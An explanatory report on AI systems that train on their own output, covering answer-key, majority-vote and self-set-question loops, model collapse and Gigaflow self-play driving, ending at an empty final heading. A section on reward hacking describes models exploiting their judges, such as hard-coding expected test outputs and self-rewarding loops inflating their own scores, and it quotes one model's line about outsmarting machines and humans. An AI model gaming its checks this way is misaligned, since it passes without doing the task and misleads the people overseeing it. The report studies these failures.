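# Self-teaching AI systems: how they train on their own data, why it is hard to trace what they learned, and how they are verified

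## What self-teaching systems are, and what it means to trace what they learned

A self-teaching AI system improves by training on material it produced itself, or through training meant to make it a better learner. For example, a language model may write thousands of answers to mathematics problems, then train on those left after a program removes the wrong ones. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, trains its driving software partly in simulation and partly on records of its own cars' driving. It has a lot of those records, judging by the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

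The name "self-teaching" is a little misleading, because these systems can use outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision. Its definition allows teacher models, automatic checkers and reward models, as long as the loop runs by itself once someone has started it. The system also needs some way of deciding which outputs are better, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition. This report calls that the judge. It can be an answer key, a program that runs tests, a majority vote, a reward formula or another model.

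People who have to approve such a system, or repair it after a crash, want to know where a given behaviour came from. This is harder to find out than with ordinary software, and explaining why requires a few concepts from machine learning.

### How a car learns to yield

A self-driving car that yields to a vehicle already on a roundabout is following its policy, the part of the software that turns sensor data into braking and steering. In recent systems the policy is largely a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, defines a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. The weights are numbers that hold everything the network has learned, so the car would no longer yield if enough of them were changed.

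Training usually starts from weights that produce roughly random driving. Engineers feed the network a recorded moment at the roundabout where a human driver yielded, and the network puts out a probability of yielding, say 0.3. The loss measures how wrong that output was. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right action, which here is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a cycle of two passes. The forward pass computes predictions for a batch of examples and adds up their losses. The backward pass works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the total. Each weight w then moves to w − η·∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss L as w changes, and η, the learning rate, scales the step.

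That is one gradient step. Afterwards the network might give 0.32 for the same moment, and the loss would be 1.14. The arithmetic contains no rule about roundabouts, but the car learns to yield through a great many of these steps, taken over many recorded moments.

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. These matter for tracing because anyone who kept Tuesday's and Friday's checkpoints can run both on the same simulated roundabout and compare their behavior.

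Imitation learning is learning from a person's recorded choices. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes its simplest form, behavioural cloning, which uses recorded pairs of what the expert saw and did to fit a policy that maps one to the other. The known weakness is that when the car drives on its own, it gets into positions the expert was never in. If it stops half a metre further into the roundabout than any driver in the recordings, it has no example of what to do next. Researchers call this mismatch distributional shift.

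Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy makes many attempts, typically in a simulator, and a formula assigns rewards and penalties, perhaps one point for getting through the roundabout and minus a hundred for a collision. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. The formula reflects the designers' idea of good driving, as well as their oversights. If it penalizes only collisions, the car may well learn to barge in, since the other drivers will usually brake.

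In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's best models are too big to run on a vehicle in real time, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them. A student can therefore learn to yield from a teacher without training on a human example of yielding.

### Data of its own making, or practice at learning

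All of these techniques can use data from people, and for a long time most driving data came from them. Waymo reports that it used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving but now has far more fully autonomous mileage. A system belongs to the first family of self-teaching systems when it trains on its own output.

Yang and colleagues distinguish three sources of such data: material that a model selects from existing collections, experience that it gains by acting in an environment, and examples that it generates from its own weights. The system itself produces only the last two. For the yielding car, the relevant source is experience. The car drives through real or simulated roundabouts, a judge scores the result, and the accepted or corrected drives go into the next round of training. In self-play, copies of the same policy also control the surrounding traffic.

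This makes a chain of versions. Checkpoint 5 learned from drives by checkpoint 4, which learned from drives by checkpoint 3. Suppose checkpoint 3 tended to wait a second too long before entering. If the judge does not penalize that, checkpoint 5 may do the same, and the recordings it was trained on will all look like normal training data.

The second family consists of systems that engineers train to learn quickly, which is called meta-learning. For example, drivers in one city might leave large gaps at roundabouts, while drivers in another pull in and expect others to make room. An ordinary driving policy trained on both cities would settle on a compromise. In meta-learning, an inner loop adapts the policy to one city using a handful of examples. An outer loop measures how well the adapted policy yields there, then changes the starting point or the method of adapting so that the policy does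 better in the next city. After training on many cities, the policy picks up local habits quickly. Its behaviour in a new city forms only once it has adapted there, so that behaviour comes partly from the long training and partly from the few local examples.

A system can belong to either family without belonging to the other. A meta-learning project may use only examples from human drivers, and a car can train on its own drives for years without getting faster at learning. Engineers can also combine the two, for example by using meta-learning to train a policy that then adapts to each new city from its own drives there.

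### Why "internal code" is the wrong phrase

The self-teaching systems described so far do not rewrite their "internal code", although popular accounts sometimes say they do. This mistake makes the auditor's job look easier than it is.

A car's ordinary program code reads the sensors, loads the network and passes commands to the brakes. Engineers wrote it, and other engineers can read it line by line. Training normally leaves this code unchanged and changes the file of weights, which nobody wrote. Some agents do rewrite their own source code, but the code they produce is at least readable. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* describes a neural network's source code as the dataset plus a rough skeleton of the network. Training compiles these into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into a binary. Karpathy adds that the result works well, but it is "very hard to tell how".

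*Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive with version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, during which the car waited at a roundabout for two others to pass and then went on. Elon Musk said that no line of code told it what a roundabout was. By his account, version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none of that". Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, make the narrower claim that a single network replaced those lines in the part of the software that drives on city streets. Even on the narrower claim, version 12 has no passage of roundabout logic for an engineer to find, as earlier code did.

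Waymo doesn't go that far. It argues in a post that decisions in a pure "end-to-end" network, which goes from raw pixels straight to steering, are hard to understand, and it runs a separate layer that checks each planned path before the car follows it. But in the same post Waymo favours fewer and larger models, so that the system learns what is relevant from data rather than from human assumptions, and the learned part of its system is therefore also large.

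Readable code does not settle every dispute. After complaints that Toyota cars had sped up on their own, NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of the company's software. They found no electronic flaw capable of causing the dangerous incidents, according to a 2011 release that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) later reposted. Barr, an expert against Toyota in the lawsuit *Bookout v. Toyota*, reached the opposite conclusion after his team had access to the source code for about 18 months. In his slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he reported bugs that could cause unintended acceleration, though he granted that he could not name with certainty the defect behind the crash in the case.

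So two competent reviews of the same kind of code disagreed, but about things a third engineer with access could check. For example, Barr put the use of one block of memory at 94%, where Toyota had told NASA 41%. An auditor can also easily print out a network's weights, but a value of 0.0173 somewhere in the millionth row means nothing by itself, and no comment beside it explains what it is for.

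### Origin, content and scope

Someone who asks why the car yielded at a roundabout may want to know the behaviour's origin, meaning which data or training step caused it. They may instead be asking about content, which is the rule the network has learned. For example, the car might respond to the approaching vehicle, the painted line or the brake lights of the car in front. A regulator may care more about scope, or the situations in which the rule will apply, such as at night, for a cyclist or where a tram line crosses the roundabout. People use "tracing" for all three, so it is easy to answer one question and believe you have answered another.

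Suppose an engineer retrains the network without 5,000 particular clips of human drivers, and the car stops yielding. She now knows which clips the behavior came from, but not what rule the network learned from them. The clips might show the dashboard as well as the road, at ten frames a second. If a driver brakes for five seconds and the dashboard's brake light comes on just after the driver presses the pedal, the light is lit in 49 of the 50 braking frames. A network with the rule "brake if the light is on" would get the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking wrong, and would match the driver everywhere else. Driving on its own, it would never start to brake, because nothing would switch the light on.

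The brake light example is a thought experiment by de Haan and colleagues. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) returns to it and traces the correlation to a common cause, a hazard on the road that makes the driver brake and, through the braking, lights the indicator. More generally, if each of n features in a scene may or may not influence the driver, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. With 20 features that is over a million, and the recordings may fit many of them about equally well.

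Some rough measurements support this. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of identical design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of them also received a record of the car's past positions. It predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989 for the other network, but it drove worse. It covered a distance of about 145 against 269, and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The distances are stronger evidence than the collision figures, which have spreads nearly as large as their averages. The experiment shows a difference in driving but doesn't identify the rule that either network had learned.

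De Haan and colleagues ran a controlled test with the video game Pong, adding a small symbol to the screen that showed the player's previous move. A network trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves on held-out examples better than a network trained without it, but scored lower when it played the game. The researchers changed nothing else, so the symbol is the likely cause. Low error on recorded data is therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned.

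Knowing what the system learned would not reveal where it learned it either. Suppose an analyst establishes that the car yields whenever the gap to an approaching vehicle is under three seconds. The rule could have come from human clips, a penalty in the reward formula or a teacher network, and each would need a different repair. On the Tesla drive that Kothari describes, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting. The head of Tesla's Autopilot software remarked that only 0.5% of human drivers fully stop. The system learned from videos of human drivers, so the rolling stop may well have come from them. But Musk also said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign, at the regulators' insistence, so the videos were not the only influence on that behaviour. A resemblance between the data and the behaviour is a reason to run a test, and nobody on the drive reported having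 run one. In a system that trains on its own drives, an earlier checkpoint may have produced the clip responsible, and the analyst would then have to trace where that checkpoint learned the behaviour.

Scope is the hardest to infer from the other two. The three-second rule does not specify whether the network registers a cyclist at dusk as an approaching vehicle. In principle, a complete account of the content would include its scope, and the weights do fully specify how the network responds to any input. But a rule that a person can read is a summary of the weights, and summaries tend to leave out unusual cases.

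Testing the car directly gives evidence about the scope of what it learned, but does not reveal the rule it follows or where that rule came from. If the car yields correctly in 9,990 of 10,000 simulated roundabouts, that is good evidence that it will do so at similar ones. But if every simulated roundabout had a freshly painted line at the entrance, the test cannot show whether the car yields to traffic in general or only where it detects a line.

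## Generate, judge, train: how a model learns from its own answers

Training on its own output is easiest to follow in a language model that answers questions, since each answer can serve as one training example. The loop runs like this:

1. Sample one or more answers to each question from the current model.
2. Let the judge accept or reject each answer.
3. Train on the accepted answers.
4. Return to step 1 with the newly trained model, and stop when its score on separate test questions no longer rises.

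In round k, the dataset D(k) contains every pair of question x and sampled answer y that the judge J accepts, meaning J(x, y) = 1. Training on D(k) produces model M(k), which generates the candidate answers for D(k+1). The training in step 3 is ordinary gradient descent, which makes the answers in D(k) more probable whether they are right or wrong. The judging in step 2 is therefore the loop's only source of information about which answers are good.

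Some versions use reinforcement learning instead of a simple filter, so training also makes the model less likely to produce rejected answers. The versions also differ in what judges the answers and who writes the questions.

### Marking against an answer key

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) took questions and answers written by people and had a model write the reasoning in between. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions from a dataset called CommonsenseQA. The prompt showed ten worked examples, and the model wrote a few lines of reasoning and an answer for each question. If the answer matched the key, the reasoning went into the training set. After each round, the researchers restarted from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, trained it on the new set, and used the newly trained model to generate the next set.

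The model gets no training signal from a question it never answers correctly, so this loop eventually stalls. The researchers therefore showed the model the right answer to each question it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and stored the reasoning without the hint. In the best run, this method covered 8.5% of the training questions. An auditor who later read those examples would take them for unaided reasoning unless someone had logged the hints.

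The final model scored 72.5% on held-out questions. GPT-J had scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers alone. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% with ordinary training. On grade-school mathematics, the method also beat ordinary training, but scores were low, at 10.7% against 5.8%.

The answer key covers only the final answer, so on a question with five options, a blind guess passes about 20% of the time, however bad the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found accepted examples that amounted to "the answer must have this property, this option has it, so this is the answer", with no argument for why the option had the property. When they made the sampling more random to collect more accepted answers, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them did worse.

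ReST-MCTS*, a later system, uses the same method but scores the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so that fewer lucky guesses get into the training set.

### What a judge's mistakes do to the data

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. The judge accepts every right answer, but also 10% of the wrong ones. The training set then has 300 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so about 19% of it is wrong (70/370). More generally, if the model is right with probability p and the judge accepts every right answer and a fraction e of the wrong ones, the expected share of wrong answers in the training set is about (1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e).

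What happens in the second round depends on why the judge makes mistakes. Suppose training works so well that the new model is right as often as its training data was, 81% of the time, and each wrong answer again has an independent 10% chance of passing the judge. Out of 1,000 new answers, about 811 are right and 189 are wrong, and 19 of the wrong ones pass. Wrong answers fall from 19% of the accepted data to 2.3%, and the odds of right to wrong improve tenfold, from 30:7 to 300:7.

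Now assume instead that the judge always accepts one kind of error, such as a correct number with the wrong unit, and catches all others. This kind makes up one in ten wrong answers. The first round again leaves 300 right answers and 70 wrong ones, but all 70 now have the same kind of error. The new model's 189 errors are therefore also of that kind, and the judge accepts them all. The training set is still 19% wrong after the second round and after every later round.

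Both judges have the same 10% error rate on the first batch. The difference shows up only in later rounds, or when someone checks which wrong answers each judge accepted. Real training imitates its data less perfectly than this, and most real judges probably make both kinds of mistake. Still, the second case explains why more rounds can't make up for a judge that keeps making the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues rank judges by strength, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's own opinion of its work at the bottom. Across many papers, they observe that stronger judges go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Because the papers also differ in other ways, this pattern is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

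### Marking by majority vote

Many questions have no answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on human-written questions without one. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

The main result is on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, went from 12.9% to 40.2% after training on the problems without their answers. The model first learns from its own initial majority vote, but it ended up scoring higher than that vote because the vote improves as the model does. On another set of problems, a smaller model's average score after training was more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score.

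The gains were uneven. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. When the researchers sorted one mathematics benchmark by difficulty and trained a smaller model on each level separately, its score rose 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest problems also shrank from about 2,300 tokens (word fragments) to about 620. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit. Researchers still disagree about whether self-training adds ability or only sharpens what a model can already do.

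Voting can work even on problems the model usually gets wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those a true answer key would have given. This happened because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either. If the right answer is 12 and the vote settles on 15, a sample that gives 40 still correctly earns 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

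The 92% is less reassuring given that the model was right only about 13% of the time. A judge that rejected every answer would have been correct on roughly 87% of them. And whenever the majority answer is wrong, the judge rewards only wrong answers.

Rewarding a model for the answer it gives most often can reinforce a shared error. Suppose 45% of its answers to a question are the same wrong answer, 30% are right, and the rest are scattered. The wrong answer wins the vote and is rewarded. If each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the wrong answer's share rises to 62% after one round and 77% after two, while the right answer's share falls to 21% and then 13%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes this cycle and proposes using external tools to check answers before rewarding them.

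Collecting more votes doesn't help, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why. Take a question with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a sample of m votes comes out against the model's more probable answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is then

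U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

When a model labels a question with two possible answers by majority vote, more votes reduce the effect of chance, so the label is more likely to be the answer the model tends to give. This helps if the model is usually right on that question, but makes a wrong label more likely if it is usually wrong. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is at least 86% with 101 votes and above 99% with 301, according to the researchers' bound.

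Wang and colleagues point out that without outside supervision there is generally no way to tell the resulting lopsided vote from well-founded confidence. Their method therefore deals only with sampling luck, by training more cautiously on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong. That should filter out noise from weak majorities, but a mistake that nearly all samples share would still pass.

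*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, compared methods that take their reward from the model itself, through votes or measures of its confidence. With every method, performance rose and then fell. How soon it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness, and less on engineering choices. Training on small datasets, however, avoided collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. Competition sets such as AIME are small, so the good results in *TTRL* are compatible with the later collapses, but those results are weak evidence of what would happen in a long run on a large dataset.

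### Letting the model set the questions

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write the questions too. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. This gives three kinds of exercise, in which the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter marks the answer by running code, so the marking doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

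The model also earns a reward for setting useful questions. It attempts each new question several times, and if it succeeds in a share s of the attempts, the reward is 1 − s. The reward is zero if s is 0 or 1, because the model learns little from a question it never solves or always solves. If it solves a question once in eight attempts, the reward is 0.875.

In the best-known result, a coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-made questions scored 48.6. In coding, the model led its best competitor by only 0.3 points. Its mathematics score rose 15 points to 39.1, although it had not practised on any mathematics questions. Several models trained on human-written mathematics questions still did better, the best of them scoring 45.8.

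"Absolute zero" refers to the questions and answers in this stage of training. The model had already gone through pretraining on a large body of existing text and code, and its strength at the start mattered. The same method added only 3.2 points to a weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B. Learning to set questions may also matter less than the name suggests. In a comparison on a single model, the average score was 45.4 when the researchers trained it only to solve questions and 46.8 when they also trained it to set them.

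Even this judge can only mark programs that always return the same output for the same input, and it checks for this by running each program twice. A program whose output varies occasionally can pass if both runs happen to give the same output, and its stored answer will then sometimes be wrong.

The interpreter also checks only the format and the final answer, not the rest of the reasoning. In one case the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They don't show that it affected anything the model did, but no part of the reward would have discouraged it. Data that a judge accepts can also carry traits of the model that wrote it, and checking the answers would not reveal them.

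An accurate judge is not enough to keep training stable. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Lin in which a model trained on coding problems with a pass-or-fail reward that could be checked. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, in some cases to near zero. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier versions did not prevent the collapse. Because the reward was accurate, something in the training process itself must have caused it. By contrast, He and colleagues saw steady improvement without collapse when they based rewards on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find, though they call this evidence preliminary.

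### Learning to exploit the judge

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to score well with the judge without doing the task the judge is meant to measure. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose the judge runs each program on four test cases that appear in the question. Among thousands of samples, a few programs will consist of four if-statements that return the four expected outputs. These programs pass, so training makes them more probable, and more of them appear in the next round. They pass even on problems the model cannot solve, where no real solutions are available to reward instead. *Absolute Zero* guards against this by showing the model half of the examples and testing its program on the rest.

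A model can game a majority vote more simply. The vote rewards agreement, so a model that answered 7 to every question would get full marks. Zuo and colleagues suggested that majority voting reduces reward hacking, but the follow-up by He and colleagues, which shares several authors with the first paper, treats reward hacking as a known risk of rewards that come from the model itself.

The risk grows when the judge is another neural network or the model itself. Chen and colleagues describe "self-rewarding" systems, in which one model both writes and grades the answers, and report that such loops end up exploiting their own judges. Typically, the judge's scores rise while accuracy stays flat. They also describe image-and-text models that learned to give consistent answers while using the image less. In a third case, a model wrote both programs and their tests, and the tests tended to have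 the same mistakes as the programs.

In all of these cases, the accepted answers have by definition passed the judge. To find where a bad habit came from, an investigator therefore also needs the rejected answers and the exact version of the judge, because those show what the loop was selecting for.

### Model collapse

A training loop can also lose information even when no single answer is wrong. Researchers call this model collapse, and it can be demonstrated with even a simple bell curve.

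Suppose the gaps in traffic that drivers accept at a roundabout follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². Someone records n gaps and fits a Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the recorded data most probable. She then discards the recordings, draws n gaps from the fitted Gaussian, fits a new Gaussian to those, and repeats.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the n points from their own mean. That mean always sits a little closer to the points than the true mean does, because the points determine it. Measured from the true mean, the expected average squared distance is σ². The sample mean misses the true mean by an expected squared distance of σ²/n, and the fitted variance comes out smaller by exactly that amount:

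expected fitted variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With n = 100, a round removes only 1% of it, but after 100 rounds only about 37% is left (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs that happen to keep a wide spread pull up the average.

Rare cases are affected most. If the standard deviation was originally one second, about one gap in 370 was more than three seconds from the average. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, with the average unchanged, fewer than one in a million are. A model trained on the later data would have practically no examples of unusually hesitant or pushy drivers.

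A judge that rejects unusual data makes this much faster. If it rejects everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, it discards less than 5% of the samples but removes about 23% of the variance. After ten rounds, about 8% of the original variance remains. Majority voting tends to have a similar effect, since it rewards the most common answer and rejects the others.

The term "model collapse" dates from 2023, and the usual reference is a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) credits the work that introduced the term with making people realize that repeatedly training models only on model output inevitably degrades them. The result attracted attention because the web contains more and more AI-generated text that future models may train on.

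*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the main reply from the same year, argues that the results showing collapse assume each generation's data replaces the last. It maintains that if the real data is kept and generated data accumulates beside it, collapse is avoided rather than merely delayed.

Suppose that in the roundabout example the original 100 gaps are kept, 100 generated ones are added each round, and each new curve is fitted to the whole pool. In round t the expected variance is then multiplied by 1 − 1/(n·t²), because the new samples are an ever smaller part of the pool. After 100 rounds about 98% of the variance is left, compared with 37% under replacement. Further rounds hardly change this, since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), the constant in the title of the *Universality* paper.

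Under accumulation, the generated data still makes the estimate worse, but only by a limited amount. After 100 rounds, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is about 1.6 times what it would be with the 100 real gaps alone. Under replacement, it is about 63 times as large.

Much of the later disagreement is about whether a limited loss like this counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares models trained on a mixture of real and generated data with models trained on the same amount of purely real data. It finds that the mixture generally does worse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero, and that the harm is greater for larger models when the generated data differs significantly from the real data. *Position* (2025), subtitled *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argues instead that the important question is whether errors grow without limit. When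 data accumulates, the errors stay bounded even though the real share falls towards zero. Both results can be true, as the roundabout example shows. The first is relevant to a developer deciding whether to add generated data to a good real dataset, while the second addresses the worry that models will get worse with every generation.

By 2026 the sides agreed that models collapse when generated data fully replaces real data, but not on how much real data is enough to prevent it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that collapse is unavoidable under full replacement, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that accumulating real data can mitigate collapse, but also repeats the finding that even a small share of generated data can cause it. It cites another study's view that the proportion of real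 data must stay sufficiently high. These results don't establish a single threshold because they rest on different models and different definitions of collapse.

In the *Universality* paper's accumulating setup, nobody has to label which records are real, as long as all records stay in the pool. But keeping the real share above some level does require those labels, which are hard to reconstruct once real and generated data have been mixed.

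## Self-play: learning to drive among copies of itself

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. It began with random moves and played against itself, and the rules of the game determined each result. Because its opponent was always a copy of itself, the opponent improved as fast as it did.

Copies of a driving policy can learn by sharing a road, even though driving has no winner. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy without recordings of human drivers.

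### The world inside Gigaflow

The researchers started with eight maps of synthetic towns, with 136 km of road in total, and stretched, sheared and mirrored them into 128 variants. Each simulated world has 1 to 150 road users at random positions, and each road user has a destination and up to three waypoints. The simulator runs 38,400 of these worlds at once.

One policy network controls all the road users, including cyclists and pedestrians. Every 0.3 seconds it receives a road user's state, the nearby road layout, and the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 neighbours. It selects one of 12 changes to that road user's forward and sideways acceleration. It doesn't receive the neighbours' destinations, which a human driver wouldn't know.

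If all the copies behaved alike, the policy would learn to cope with only one style of driving, so Gigaflow varies the reward between them. The reward has nine terms, which encourage behaviour such as reaching waypoints and keeping to the lane, and penalize collisions, harsh braking or crossing a stop line at a red light. In each episode, the simulator gives each agent new random weights for most of these terms. The collision penalty, for example, is α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, the penalty ranges from 1 to 4 points. The policy receives the weights of the agent it is driving, but not those of the other cars it meets. The same network can therefore drive one car recklessly and another cautiously, without being told how the cars around it will behave.

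The simulator also occasionally blinds up to 5% of agents to other vehicles and causes up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason. It leaves these agents' drives out of the training data, so the policy practices avoiding bad drivers without training on their mistakes.

Some of the design keeps the policy from exploiting its reward function. Like most reinforcement learning, Gigaflow discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.999 per step. Waiting ten seconds at a red light therefore reduces the value of an agent's later rewards by about 3%, but waiting a minute would reduce it by 18%, and with a long enough wait, running the light would bring more reward than stopping. The researchers therefore capped red lights at ten seconds during training, and they report that the finished policy also waits at much longer ones.

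### How the policy improves

Gigaflow uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. In addition to the policy, PPO needs a second network, the critic, which predicts the total reward an agent can expect from its current situation. The researchers plotted these predictions as maps of danger on the road. The policy and the critic have about 3 million weights each.

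After each batch of driving, the training program compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. The difference is the action's advantage, A, which is positive if things went better than predicted. Suppose that at a roundabout the policy brakes with probability 0.3, and braking turns out to have a positive advantage. Training should make braking more likely, but one lucky outcome shouldn't change the policy drastically. PPO therefore takes the ratio r of the action's new probability to its old one, and maximizes the average of

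min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits and ε is 0.2 in Gigaflow. Once the probability of braking reaches 0.36, r is 1.2, and raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage had been negative, the incentive to lower the probability would have stopped at 0.24. The agents then drive again with the new policy.

Most driving teaches the policy very little. A car going straight along an empty road gets almost exactly the reward the critic predicted, so the advantage is close to zero and the weights barely change. Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of all steps and raises training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. The filter also seems to improve the result. In a comparison using less compute, the policy trained without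 it levelled off at a much lower score on one benchmark and failed to reach as many as 5% of its destinations in time.

A full run simulates more than a trillion steps, covers 1.6 billion km, and finishes in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million km, the computing costs under $8,000. The run also produces far too much driving for anyone to search afterwards for the origin of a habit.

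### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested a single trained policy on three driving benchmarks without further training. All three use closed-loop simulation, in which at least some of the traffic reacts to the tested car. On nuPlan, which uses recordings from four cities, the policy scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier method. On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by Waymo, it collided in 0.43% of scenarios, while the best earlier learned policy, trained by behavioural cloning, collided in 4.59%. On a set of long routes in CARLA, a simulator with synthetic towns, it scored 92, compared with 83 for a hand-designed driver.

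CARLA provides the weakest evidence that the policy can handle new roads, because Gigaflow's training maps are altered versions of CARLA's maps. The other two benchmarks use real road layouts that the policy had never practised on, but the surrounding cars only partly reproduce human driving. Their starting positions come from recordings, as do their paths in Waymax. A formula called the Intelligent Driver Model sets their speed based on the gap ahead.

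Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision on these two benchmarks. On nuPlan there were 15 in 1,118 scenarios. In nine of them, faulty starting positions or sensor noise made the collision unavoidable, for example by placing another road user inside the car's outline. In four, a pedestrian on a fixed path walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and in the other two, another vehicle ran a red light, so by this count the policy caused none of the 15.

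In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers blamed 55.6% of them on the simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved straight into the car, and 41.7% on scenes that began with a collision already under way. They found the policy at fault in the other five, which it could have avoided. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of the incidents, so others can check their judgments.

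The figure of 17.5 years between incidents, or over 3 million km, comes from a separate test in which 50 copies of the policy shared each world. The researchers set every copy's reward weights for cautious driving, removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, and made each copy drive as if its car were slightly larger than it was. They cite a human average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States, but unlike human drivers, the policy shared the road only with careful copies of itself.

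The Waymax scenarios last eight seconds each, about 98 hours in total, so five avoidable collisions amount to one every 20 hours. That isn't a fair estimate for ordinary roads either, because the scenes include merges and difficult turns, and other factors contributed to the collisions. Still, the difference between 20 hours and 17.5 years suggests that a system's record among copies of itself is weak evidence of how it will drive among others.

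### What the simulator leaves out

In all of these tests, the policy received the positions of other road users as numbers, so it never had to detect them in camera images. It did face some bad data, because nuPlan and Waymax contain errors from real perception systems, such as wrong traffic-light states. But the tests don't show how it would drive with live cameras and sensors, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that claims about real roads must wait until someone transfers such a policy there.

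Gigaflow also simplifies the physics. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play project, points out that all of Gigaflow's road users share one model of vehicle motion. A pedestrian is in effect a very small vehicle that has to steer and cannot step sideways.

Small differences in physics can make a trained policy fail, even when it moves only from one simulator to another. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. In a second simulator, CARLA, the policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress until the researchers randomly varied the cars' response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training.

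### Conventions that only the copies share

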